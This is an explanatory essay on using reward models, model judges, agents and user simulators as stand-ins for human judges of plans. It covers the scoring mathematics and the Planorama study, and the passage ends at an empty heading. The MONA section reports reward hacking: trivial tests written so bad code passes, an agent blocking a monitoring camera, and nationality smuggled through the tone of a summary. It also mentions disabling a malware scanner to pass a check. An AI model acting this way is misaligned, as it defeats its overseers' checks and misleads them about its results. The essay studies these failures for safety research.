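# Reward models and AI agents as stand-ins for people judging plans, and whether they capture what helps

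## What a stand-in for a human judge of plans is meant to do

People often ask an AI system for help with a task they will carry out themselves, and the system answers with a plan, which is a list of steps. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses trivia questions as the tasks. One question is who built the castle that shares its name with the city where the author of *Species Plantarum* studied. A language model wrote two plans for answering it. The longer plan has four steps: find the author, find the institution that educated the author, find the city it is in, and find out who built the castle of that name. The shorter plan has three: find the city, find the castle, and find the builder. The shorter plan is quicker to read, but its first step combines three searches, which a reader who has never heard of Carl Linnaeus will have to work out. A developer who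 wants the language model to write better plans must decide which of the two to reward.

A developer could show people two plans and ask which they prefer, or watch people use them. Increasingly, developers use another model instead. A stand-in is any model that judges, chooses or carries out a plan in place of a person.

Research on automated planning defines "plan" more strictly than everyday speech does. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, start from a list of facts that can be true or false and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In a standard example, the planner has to stack coloured blocks and can pick up a block only if nothing lies on top of it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the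 initial state to a state in which the goal conditions hold. Balepur and colleagues adopt this definition, with the question as the initial state, the steps as the actions, and answering correctly and quickly as the goal.

A program can check a plan for the blocks by running through it, because the rules fix what every action does. Nobody has such rules for "find the castle". Whether that step works depends on the person searching, the search engine and the page that comes up. Valmeekam and colleagues remark that people who judge loosely specified plans often give them the benefit of the doubt when the steps sound plausible but would not work. The definition depends on what happens when somebody follows the plan, which a judge who only reads the plan has to guess.

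### From people's choices to a score

Developers commonly teach a language model what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. Next they collect preferences by showing a person a request and two answers and having them pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer with a single number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

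The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their results. Give every item a positive strength p. The chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), so a team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. For reward models, developers write the strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes

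P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives the shorter castle plan a score of 1.5 and the longer one 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1, is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick the shorter plan. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100.

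Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the model to reduce it. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the person picked the shorter plan and about 1.31 if they picked the longer one. The scores therefore change more when the person makes a choice to which the model gave a low probability. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

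*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats this number as a local approximation. Using the formula does not commit anyone to the view that human values lie on a single scale. The score reflects whatever people responded to when they compared the kinds of answers they saw, and their choices are much weaker evidence about other kinds. For plans, this means the loss depends on the request, the chosen plan and the rejected plan, but not on whether anybody found the builder of the castle.

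A reward model can also pick a plan directly, with no further training of the language model. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that have already done damage on a computer, for instance by installing a software update that turned out to be malicious. The system could stop the malicious process and cut the network connection, restore everything from a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. The researchers showed people written scenarios, each with two recovery plans, and collected 1,130 choices between plans. They then built a reward model that ranks the candidate plans before the system acts on one. The people who chose also rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed and likelihood of success, but they saw only written descriptions, so their ratings were predictions.

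### Four kinds of stand-in

A reward model scores one plan at a time. Balepur and colleagues gave theirs a short exchange in which a user asks for a plan to answer a question accurately and quickly, and an assistant replies with the plan. They scored two plans this way and counted the higher-scoring one as the reward model's choice.

A model judge is a general language model instructed to choose the better of two answers. It needs no training on a fresh set of human choices, and Lambert attributes its popularity to the cost of collecting them. One influential prompt tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests its designers were concerned that these could bias its choice. For plans, Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, which of two plans would help a human user answer a question more accurately and quickly. The model had to reply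 with a single letter. They asked again with the order of the plans swapped, and recorded a tie unless the same plan won both times.

An agent does the task rather than giving an opinion. It is a language model that can call tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Balepur and colleagues used a common design called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a short piece of reasoning, makes a tool call and receives the result. With the four-step castle plan, such an agent starts with only the step about the author. It sends a search query and gets back the first paragraph of a Wikipedia page, along with the five sentences closest to the query. After it submits a name, it receives the next step. The researchers record whether the final answer is right and how many seconds the agent took, as they would for a person. The agent is useful as a stand-in only if the plans that work well for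 it also work well for people.

A user simulator takes the person's part in a conversation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for mathematics tutoring and document writing. A language model receives the user's problem and background, the conversation so far, and perhaps notes on how that user writes, then produces the user's next message. The assistant under test replies, and the two take turns until the conversation ends. The simulator needs information that the assistant lacks, such as what a student already understands or what tone a letter should have, because otherwise the assistant could finish the job without any conversation. A rater, which can be another language model or a fixed measure, then scores either the conversation or its product. The rater is separate from the simulator, so even a test with a convincing simulated student is no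 use if the rater scores the tutor inaccurately.

### Why developers use them

The most obvious reason to use a stand-in is that it costs less than a person. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of the same judgement from a leading model at under a cent. Whole conversations with people cost more. Those that Dou and colleagues collected lasted more than 20 minutes and cost $5.33 each for tutoring and $6.50 for document writing, though an appendix gives the pay for a tutoring task as $7.50. Their best simulators, which had a profile of the user in the prompt, cost $0.09 and $0.10 respectively. Low prices also encourage heavier use, and the same researchers spent around $10,000 on human annotation and around $50,000 on calls to models across all their experiments.

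Finding out which of two plans works better takes more work than asking someone which they prefer. One person can compare two plans in the time it takes to read them. To compare results, researchers need several people to carry out each plan, and the same person can't try both, because they would already know the answer when they started the second. An agent doesn't remember its first attempt unless someone supplies that memory, and many copies can run at once.

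A stand-in should also let a developer run the same test on every version of an assistant. Dou and colleagues point out that each new round of human testing brings in different people, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the previous round. Simulated users can keep the same profiles, so the developer of a tutor, for example, can test each version with the same simulated students.

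A test can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data have a lot of noise and little bias, while preference data from models have little noise and a lot of bias. Averaging over more judgements reduces noise but not bias. The "little bias" of human data is best understood to mean that the data accurately reflect what people prefer, which leaves open whether people prefer what helps them.

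### Choice, result and later rating

Suppose a woman reads the two castle plans and, before trying either, picks the one with three steps as her preferred plan. She follows it, and her result is the name she types in 100 seconds later, which is right or wrong. Someone then asks how good the help was, and she says 8 out of 10.

The three do not necessarily agree. She might choose the short plan for its brevity and lose a minute on its first step. She might give an 8 to a plan that led her to the wrong castle, because nobody told her it was the wrong one, or because the steps were clear and she blamed her own searching. Dou and colleagues measured rating and result separately in their tutoring task, where participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10 after the conversation and also submitted a final solution.

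One plan is more helpful than another if people actually do the task more accurately and faster with it. One person's result can't show which plan is more helpful, since that person may be unusually good at searching, or lucky. Researchers need results from several people on each plan, and they need to allow for differences in skill. The more accurate plan may also be the slower one, and then the researchers have to decide how to weigh wrong answers against slow ones.

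Stand-ins differ in whether they imitate a person's choice before using a plan, the result of using it, or the person's rating afterward. A reward model trained on comparisons of unused plans imitates the choice. A model judge can be asked about results, such as which plan would help more, but its answer is still a prediction from the text. An agent produces a real result of its own, which may not resemble a person's. A simulator with a rater imitates the later rating if the rater scores the conversation, and something closer to the result if it scores the finished solution or document.

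Researchers can test a stand-in for a human judge on whether it picks the plans people pick and on whether it picks the plans that help people succeed. Both tests can use the agreement rate, which is the share of plan pairs on which two sources pick the same plan, with 50% being chance. For the first test, a researcher compares the stand-in's picks with those of people who have read the plans. The second requires a record of how people fared with each plan, which a set of preference labels does not contain. A good score on the first test does not guarantee a good score on the second, because a reward model that reproduced every human choice would pick the helpful plan only as often as people do by reading.

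## What theory says about copying human choices

Suppose 70% of people pick the three-step castle plan after reading both, but people who follow the four-step plan find the right builder more often. A reward model with unlimited data on this pair, trained exactly as intended, will still give the less helpful three-step plan a higher score. If the model gives the three-step plan a probability s of being picked, its average loss is −0.7 log s − 0.3 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the three-step plan's score is then higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

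More data would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It considers a reward model fitted to a whole population's preferences, with no sampling error and no limit on the model's capacity. If the formula linking scores to choices is correct and raters tend to favour answers that endorse the user's view, the fitted reward favours those answers too. Training a language model against that reward can amplify the bias but does not create it. The same reasoning applies when raters share a preference for short plans.

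A reward model can average out mistakes that raters make independently, but it learns the mistakes that most of them share. If each rater has a 30% chance of misreading the plans and picking the worse one, the better plan still gets about 70% of the choices and the higher score. The model can therefore be right more often than any one of the people it learned from.

A developer could try to correct for people's mistakes by modeling how they err. Reward learning often includes a "rationality" parameter, which sets how reliably people choose the option they value more and usually has the same value for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method that changes this value where a language model detects a likely cognitive bias, and reports that this improved the learned reward even when the detection was imperfect. *A Descriptive and Normative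 Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points to earlier work that infers people's mistaken beliefs along with their goals. But one choice can fit several explanations. A woman who picks the three-step plan may like short plans, or she may believe that a single search will turn up the city where Linnaeus studied. The developer can't tell which from her choice alone, and so has to assume an answer or look at what happens when people use the plan.

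### How much agreement guarantees

Suppose a stand-in picks the same plan as people 67% of the time, and people pick the helpful plan 54% of the time. These rates are close to those that Balepur and colleagues measured. In 100 pairs of plans, people pick the helpful plan 54 times, and the stand-in disagrees with them 33 times. Because each pair has only two plans, the stand-in picks the helpful one whenever it disagrees with a wrong choice. If all 33 disagreements fall on pairs that people got wrong, the stand-in picks the helpful plan 54 + 33 = 87 times. If all 33 fall on pairs that people got right, it picks the helpful plan 54 − 33 = 21 times.

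For the general case, let x be the share of pairs on which people are right and the stand-in agrees with them. The share on which people are wrong and the stand-in disagrees is then 1 − r − h + x. Adding the two gives the stand-in's rate of picking the helpful plan:

1 − r − h + 2x

The share x cannot be larger than r or h, and it cannot be smaller than 0 or r + h − 1. With those limits, the stand-in's rate of being right lies between |r + h − 1| and 1 − |r − h|. For example, a stand-in that agrees 67% of the time with people who are right 54% of the time could be right anywhere from 21% to 87% of the time.

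If the stand-in's disagreements with people are unrelated to whether people are right, x equals rh and the stand-in finds the helpful plan at a rate of rh + (1 − r)(1 − h), or about 0.51 here. This rate also equals 1/2 + 2(r − 1/2)(h − 1/2). People are 4 points above chance at finding the helpful plan and the stand-in is 17 points above chance at matching people, so the stand-in is 2 × 0.17 × 0.04, or about 1.4 points, above chance at finding the helpful plan. If it agreed with people 90% of the time, it would still find the helpful plan only about 53% of the time.

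Agreement with people guarantees that a stand-in does better than chance only when its agreement rate and people's accuracy add up to more than 150%. If people are right 54% of the time, the stand-in has to match them on more than 96% of pairs. If people are right 90% of the time, it has to match them on more than 60%. A high agreement rate is therefore good evidence of a stand-in's accuracy only on tasks that people judge well.

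Real stand-ins could depart from the independence assumed here in either direction. A model judge with more knowledge than the raters may disagree with them mainly where they are wrong. A reward model that has learned to score neat phrasing highly, as the raters do, may agree with them most where the phrasing misled them, and would then do worse than 51%.

The bounds also assume that one plan in each pair is more helpful, that there are no ties, and that both rates come from the same pairs. Researchers must also estimate which plan helped from a limited number of attempts, and mistakes in that estimate usually pull the measured h toward 50%. If the estimate were right only 80% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to people's choices, a measured 54% would correspond to a true rate of about 57%.

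### From agreement to lost benefit

An agreement rate treats a narrow miss and a disaster alike. To see what a weak stand-in costs, suppose that every plan has a true value (how much it helps) and a score from the stand-in, and that across plans the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation c. Draw two plans at random. Statisticians use a measure called Kendall's tau for the chance that two quantities rank such a pair the same way minus the chance that they rank it in opposite ways. For normal variables it equals (2/π) arcsin(c), as *Generation and Simulation of Synthetic Datasets with Copulas* (2022) sets out. The two chances add up to 1, so

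agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

An agreement rate of 55% between score and true value means a correlation of about 0.16. The 55% is agreement with what helps, not the agreement with people called r above.

Suppose a developer generates 16 plans and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, calculated from an integral in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). When value and score are both measured in standard deviations, a plan's expected value is c times its score, so the chosen plan is better than an average plan by 0.16 × 1.77, or about 0.28 standard deviations, on average. A score that tracked value perfectly would gain the full 1.77. Among 100 typical plans ranked from worst to best, a plan 0.28 standard deviations above average would be near the 61st, and one 1.77 above would be near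 the 96th.

| Agreement with the more helpful plan | Correlation c | Average gain from the best of 16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 67% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 |

On these assumptions, small improvements near chance matter a lot, since raising agreement from 55% to 60% nearly doubles the gain. The assumptions can be loosened a little because the formula for agreement depends only on the order of the plans. As *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional Kendall's rank correlation matrix with dependence* (2021) notes, it therefore holds under any transformation that keeps the order. The gain in standard deviations still depends on the true values being normally distributed and on the 16 plans resembling those on which the developer measured agreement.

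The larger risk is that errors may be worse among the top-scoring plans. If a score is the true value plus independent normal noise, selecting harder on the score always increases the true value. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), however, true reward sometimes fell as the score kept rising. The researchers concluded that the noise had a different distribution or that something besides noise was involved. A stand-in might rank ordinary pairs of plans fairly well and still give its highest scores to a few very polished plans that send people to the wrong page.

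Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and let each model in turn act as the true standard for the other nine. They used those nine to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and checked the results against the standard. Accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the outcome when the reward model only picked answers, and about 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different outcomes. With one standard, harder selection did almost no damage, while with another the true score declined for nearly every reward model. The experiment did not measure human benefit, since the standards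 were themselves reward models, but it shows that the table above gives a rough estimate and not a guarantee.

### Why people misjudge plans in advance

Economists usually infer how much people value an outcome from their choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this inferred value decision utility and contrast it with experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time, so each morning he is indifferent between them. His choices give the toasters equal decision utility, although the one that shocks him has much lower experienced utility.

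People with normal memories make related mistakes. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more seconds while it warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and some extra. People's memories of such episodes followed the average of their discomfort at the worst and final moments, and duration had little effect. Among colonoscopy patients, the correlation between the procedure's duration and their later rating of it was 0.03.

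This warning applies to later ratings as well as early choices. A person may remember a plan that took three minutes and ended on an easy step more fondly than a faster plan. Timing how long each plan takes avoids this problem. Judging in advance is also not always worse. Kahneman and colleagues report that when participants in unpublished experiments compared descriptions of the short and long cold-water trials side by side, they almost always preferred the short one. The text of a plan, unlike those descriptions, leaves out some of what matters.

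*Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2006; first published in 2000) treats wanting something as a prediction that one will like it. Miswanting is getting what one wanted and not liking it, as when someone orders a cheeseburger, receives a normal one and doesn't want to eat it. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) traces such errors to how people imagine the future. They put themselves in the situation, leave out much of its context and represent time poorly. When asked how happy a blind person is, they tend to imagine the moment of going blind rather than years of living without sight.

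These findings are about feelings, whereas someone choosing a castle plan is predicting how well it will perform. Errors could arise in a similar way, because a reader pictures a search that works the first time, as seen by someone who already understands the question. The psychology makes misjudgement plausible, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens with plans.

### The case for copying choices

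Even if people misjudge which plan will help, developers may still have reason to copy their choices, because people care about more than accuracy and speed. A student may want the plan that teaches her how to solve the next problem. A man planning a week of meals may reject the most efficient plan because he enjoys cooking, and a patient may refuse a quick way of getting advice because it means sharing her medical records. Their choices can reflect all of this without anyone having to list it in advance, whereas a developer who replaces those choices with a measure of success is deciding for them what success means.

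Most people think adults should be free to choose a slower plan, even for no reason they could defend. Balepur and colleagues, who favour learning from results, warn that optimising for helpfulness alone risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect. They suggest keeping the helpful substance and adapting the presentation to the user's taste. This works when users object to the presentation, but it does not help users who want something that the helpfulness measure leaves out.

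The best reply separates a person's goals from her predictions. Balepur and colleagues asked participants which plan would help them answer more accurately and quickly. A participant who picked the slower and less accurate plan made a factual mistake, by a standard she had accepted, rather than expressing an unusual value. Respecting her goal gives no reason to copy the mistake. Similarly, most people would warn the amnesiac man about the toaster, and few would think they had overridden his wishes.

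The evidence from Kahneman and colleagues undermines one common argument against paternalism, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that those in charge will abuse their power are better reasons to leave people alone, and neither depends on people being good at prediction.

The method that reinterprets feedback with a language model runs into the same issue. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* acknowledges that letting a model decide what is true despite explicit feedback risks paternalism. The researchers respond that they reinterpret feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people's choices to be less rational. This does restrict the method, but those experiments establish tendencies across many people and can't show that a particular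 user is mistaken today. The correction also happens during training, when she has no chance to object. It would be less intrusive to use the same knowledge to show her both plans, along with how other people fared on each, and let her choose.

### The case for copying results

A plan helps someone who asks who built a castle if it leads her to the answer sooner, however the plan looked beforehand. Results can expose a mistake that the user, the raters and the reward model all share. Comparing their judgements won't reveal it, but it will show up when people follow the plan and fail. Results can also reveal good plans that no one would have picked. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained only to make moves that experts approved of would probably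 not have played it.

People can judge results without timing a task or checking answers against a key. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method called RLHS, in which raters judge advice after seeing a simulated outcome, so a person still makes the judgement, but with more information.

One objection, which the student also raised, is that the recorded result may be a poor substitute for what the user wanted. A developer can answer it by measuring more, such as whether the user can solve a similar problem a week later, though this is slower and costs more. The harder objection is that rewarding a system for results encourages any method that produces them, including shortcuts. A plan that contained the answer would beat every other plan on accuracy and speed, so Balepur and colleagues had to instruct the language models that wrote their plans never to reveal it. Developers may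 not anticipate every such shortcut.

### The case for approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method around this problem. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. They are most worried about hacks spread over several steps, where an early step that looks harmless sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits each action with the rewards that come afterward:

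ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

In myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer, who can be a person or a model, estimates how useful each of the agent's actions will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea, but it gets no reward for an incomprehensible first step toward a hack.

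The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. A model judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and bad code that passed them. MONA earned a lower recorded reward, yet its code did better on a separate set of good tests. In another setting, a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera monitoring the hole so that it could push in a second box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

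The remaining setting is the most relevant to stand-ins. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

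Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed model make the loan decision from the summary, and used the result as the approval instead of the overseer's opinion. The hacking returned, because the agent learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its summaries. A developer who rewards plans by running an agent on them would create a similar incentive. The plan writer could learn wording that steers that agent to the right answer without helping a person.

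This case has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. MONA rules out strategies like Move 37, which overseers can't recognise as good beforehand. It also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and the researchers give sycophantic answers as an example. A plan written in one reply is also a single step. Their analysis shows that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. For a plan that a person will follow, the original problem returns, because raters judge the plan before it is used, when brevity and polish can mislead them.

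The safety argument is much stronger when an AI agent carries out the plan itself and can affect how people measure its success. For example, an agent cleaning up an infected computer could pass a malware check by disabling the scanner. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They were preparing for future agents whose strategies people could no longer follow.

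A developer could combine the approaches by having people or models veto unacceptable plans and then ranking the rest by results. The veto would stop methods that an overseer can recognise as bad, such as disabling the scanner, but a hack that looks harmless would get through and still be rewarded for its results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from using an overseer's prediction to using simulated outcomes to using real ones. They generally expect more dependence on outcomes to bring higher measured reward and less safety. How much to rely on outcomes depends on what a bad plan could do before somebody noticed, which might be wasting a few minutes on the wrong castle or permanently erasing a disk.

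## An experiment in which people chose plans and then carried them out

Balepur and colleagues built a website called Planorama to measure how often people misjudge plans. On it, 126 people answered maths and trivia questions using plans from language models. Most participants first voted on which of two plans would help them more, then followed one of the two, which let the researchers compare votes with results.

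### Voting for a plan and then following one

The 150 maths questions were school-level word problems from GSM8k that take several steps. The 150 trivia questions, nearly all from MQuAKE, each required combining several facts, as the castle question does. The researchers wanted questions hard enough for a plan to matter, so they kept only those that GPT-4o answered wrongly without one. Many of these were hard only because they were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer, so the researchers went through the whole set twice and rewrote the faulty ones.

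Four language models from 2024 wrote the plans: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3 405B. Each model wrote both plans for about a quarter of the questions. The models were told to make the two plans differ in strategy, detail or number of steps, and to make both as quick to follow as possible. Plans were not allowed to reveal an answer, and maths plans were also not allowed to repeat the numbers in the question. The average plan had about three steps.

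The participants came from university courses and online forums. They earned course credit or $1 a question, and the 12 who did best on accuracy and speed each received another $50. On each question, a participant read two plans in random order and picked the one they thought would help more, or marked a tie. Planorama then assigned one of the plans at random. The participant's choice did not affect the assignment or earn a bonus, so participants had little reason to think hard about it. However, the researchers included two comparisons in which one plan was clearly wrong, along with two checks during the tasks, and excluded the seven people who failed them.

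Planorama showed the assigned plan one step at a time. Participants could type an answer to each step before moving on, and had a calculator for maths questions or a search tool that returned Wikipedia pages for trivia questions. They could keep trying until they got the final answer right or 180 seconds ran out, but only the first attempt counted toward accuracy. One participant submitted 81.78 when the answer had to be a whole number and immediately changed it to 82, but this still counted as wrong.

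A third of the participants did not vote but could switch plans partway through. Few switched, and the researchers excluded those attempts. Non-voters who kept their assigned plan did about as well as the voters, so reading both plans beforehand does not seem to have changed overall performance much.

The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions, meaning attempts to answer a question by following a plan. That is about 35 executions per participant and just over 7 per plan. An appendix gives averages of 9.0 executions per maths plan and 7.9 per trivia plan, but these would imply a total of about 5,050 executions. The true number of people per plan is probably between seven and nine.

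### Scoring plans with item response theory

With so few people on each plan, random assignment can easily give one plan the stronger solvers, and nobody could try both plans for the same question to correct for this. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's skill and each test item's difficulty from the same set of answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses it to measure how well language models plan, with the models as test-takers. In Planorama the test-takers are people, and each item is a question combined with one of its plans, so the castle question makes two items.

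The simplest version of the theory has one number for each person and one for each item:

P(correct) = sigmoid(θ − β)

Here θ is the person's skill and β is the item's difficulty. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares a person with an item instead of one plan with another. Someone whose skill is 1 above the difficulty therefore has a 73% chance of success. Each participant answered about 35 questions, so their results on the other questions show whether their success with a particular plan came more from the plan or from their own ability.

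Planorama uses a version with one more number for each item:

P(correct) = sigmoid(γ(θ − β))

The new number γ, called discriminability, sets how sharply the chance of success depends on skill. If someone's skill exceeds the difficulty by 1, their chance of success is 88% when γ is 2 and 62% when γ is 0.5.

Speed has a similar formula. The model assumes that the logarithm of a person's time follows a normal distribution with this average:

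μ + γₜ(βₜ − θ)

The subscript t marks the versions of difficulty and discriminability that apply to time. Suppose μ is 4.2, which corresponds to 67 seconds. If βₜ is 0.5 above the person's skill and γₜ is 0.4, the average rises to 4.4, or about 81 seconds. On a log scale, going from 30 seconds to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120. The researchers used times only from correct answers, because a long failed attempt could mean the plan was confusing or that it kept the person motivated.

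The difficulties for accuracy and time are each a linear function, with a positive slope, of a single underlying difficulty. A plan that leads to more correct and faster answers therefore gets a lower underlying difficulty. The two plans for a question share whatever makes the question itself hard, so the plan with the lower difficulty is the more helpful one. Wrong answers are weighed against slow ones in whatever way best fits the data, and a user who would happily spend another minute to avoid a mistake might weigh them differently.

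Giving each plan a single difficulty score can also hide differences between users. Suppose plan A has a difficulty of 0 and a discriminability of 2, while plan B has 0.3 and 0.5. Plan A counts as more helpful because its difficulty is lower. A person with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance of success with plan A and 59% with plan B, but a person with a skill of −1 has a 12% chance with plan A and 34% with plan B. Among the trivia questions, the castle question has one of the three largest gaps in discriminability between its two plans. Its four-step plan separated strong solvers from weak ones much more than its three-step plan did, which the researchers attribute to demanding instructions such as "Ascertain". Which castle plan helps more may therefore depend on the user's skill.

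The published formulas also allow a plan's discriminability to be negative, which would reverse the meaning of its difficulty. The researchers checked that, across plans, lower difficulty generally went with higher accuracy and shorter times, so this is unlikely to have affected many labels.

### How often people picked the helpful plan

The majority vote picked the more helpful plan in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, with ties counted as half. Balepur and colleagues report that most voters preferred the less helpful plan in 129 of the 300 pairs. These figures imply that the vote was right in 152 pairs and tied in 19.

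The researchers also tried simpler definitions of helpfulness, to see whether item response theory was responsible for the result.

| How the researchers decided which plan helped more | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy alone | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Time alone | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| Average accuracy, with time to break ties | 50.0% | 53.7% |

With 150 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so most of these figures are compatible with guessing. The exception is time in maths, where voters picked the faster plan 61.3% of the time. People apparently have some idea which maths plan will be quicker, even if they can't tell which will lead to the right answer. One result out of eight could stand out partly by luck, but this difference is large enough to take seriously.

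Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans. How well the data support this conclusion depends on how accurately they could identify the more helpful plan.

### How reliable the labels are

Suppose 80% of people succeed with one plan and 70% with the other, and nine people try each. The better plan will have more successes 59% of the time, the worse plan will have more 22% of the time, and they will tie 19% of the time. Someone who always knew which plan was truly better would agree with the recorded order only about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. With true success rates of 90% and 60%, that figure rises to about 94%, but few pairs of competently written plans are likely to differ so much.

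Times provide extra information, so Planorama's labels are probably somewhat better than this. Suppose one plan takes 20% longer than the other and the logarithms of people's times have a standard deviation of 0.5. Nine recorded times for each plan would then put the two in the right order in about 78% of cases. No predictor, human or artificial, could score close to 100% against labels this noisy.

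The researchers fitted their model five times from different starting points, and all five runs agreed on which plan in every pair was more helpful. The fit is therefore stable, but another nine people might still have produced different labels. An appendix gives item response results of 52.7% for maths and 54.3% for trivia, which differ from those in the main text by the equivalent of one maths pair and two trivia pairs.

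Research on item response theory gives similar reasons for caution. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, cite a common recommendation of 500 test-takers for the two-parameter model. In their own simulations of linked tests, samples below 100 were too small to recover the true values adequately. *Estimability before accuracy*, which simulates classroom tests, reports a typical error in an item's estimated difficulty of 0.64 with 40 test-takers and 0.22 with 200. If γ is 1, an error of 0.64 can make an even chance of success look like 65%.

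Planorama had 126 participants, but fewer than ten of them tried any one item. Its model is Bayesian and learns the typical difficulty and the spread of difficulties from all the items, which gives it an advantage over the simplest methods. *HBMIRT*, which describes software for this kind of analysis, cites several studies in which such models worked with rather small samples. The models manage this partly by pulling uncertain estimates toward the average. König, Spoden and Frey (2022), in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, discuss the bias that can result when this pull is stronger than intended. Even when the pull works well, it makes extreme estimates more sensible but doesn't show which of two plans is better.

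The vote was right in 53.8% of all 300 pairs, but mistaken labels have probably pulled that figure toward 50%. If 68% of the labels were right, and the mistakes were unrelated to how people voted, the true rate would be about 61%. Allowing for the margin of error on 300 pairs, it could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. People's accuracy at choosing plans may therefore be noticeably higher than the uncorrected figures, although the data don't show that it is.

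It is also hard to tell how much the two plans in a pair usually differed. Balepur and colleagues sorted each pair into a better and a worse plan by their observed results, and found clear differences between the groups. But sorting this way produces a gap even between equally good plans. If two plans both had a true success rate of 80% and nine people tried each, the one that happened to do better would lead by about 15 percentage points on average. In trivia, the plans that helped people also tended to work better for an AI agent, which is some independent evidence of real differences.

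Researchers would need about 60 people on each plan to put two plans with true success rates of 80% and 70% in the right order nine times out of ten. For all 600 plans, that would take about 36,000 executions, roughly eight times as many as Planorama collected. The study of people already cost $4,000. Researchers with a similar budget would have to test fewer pairs of plans to put more people on each.

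### Results on chosen and rejected plans

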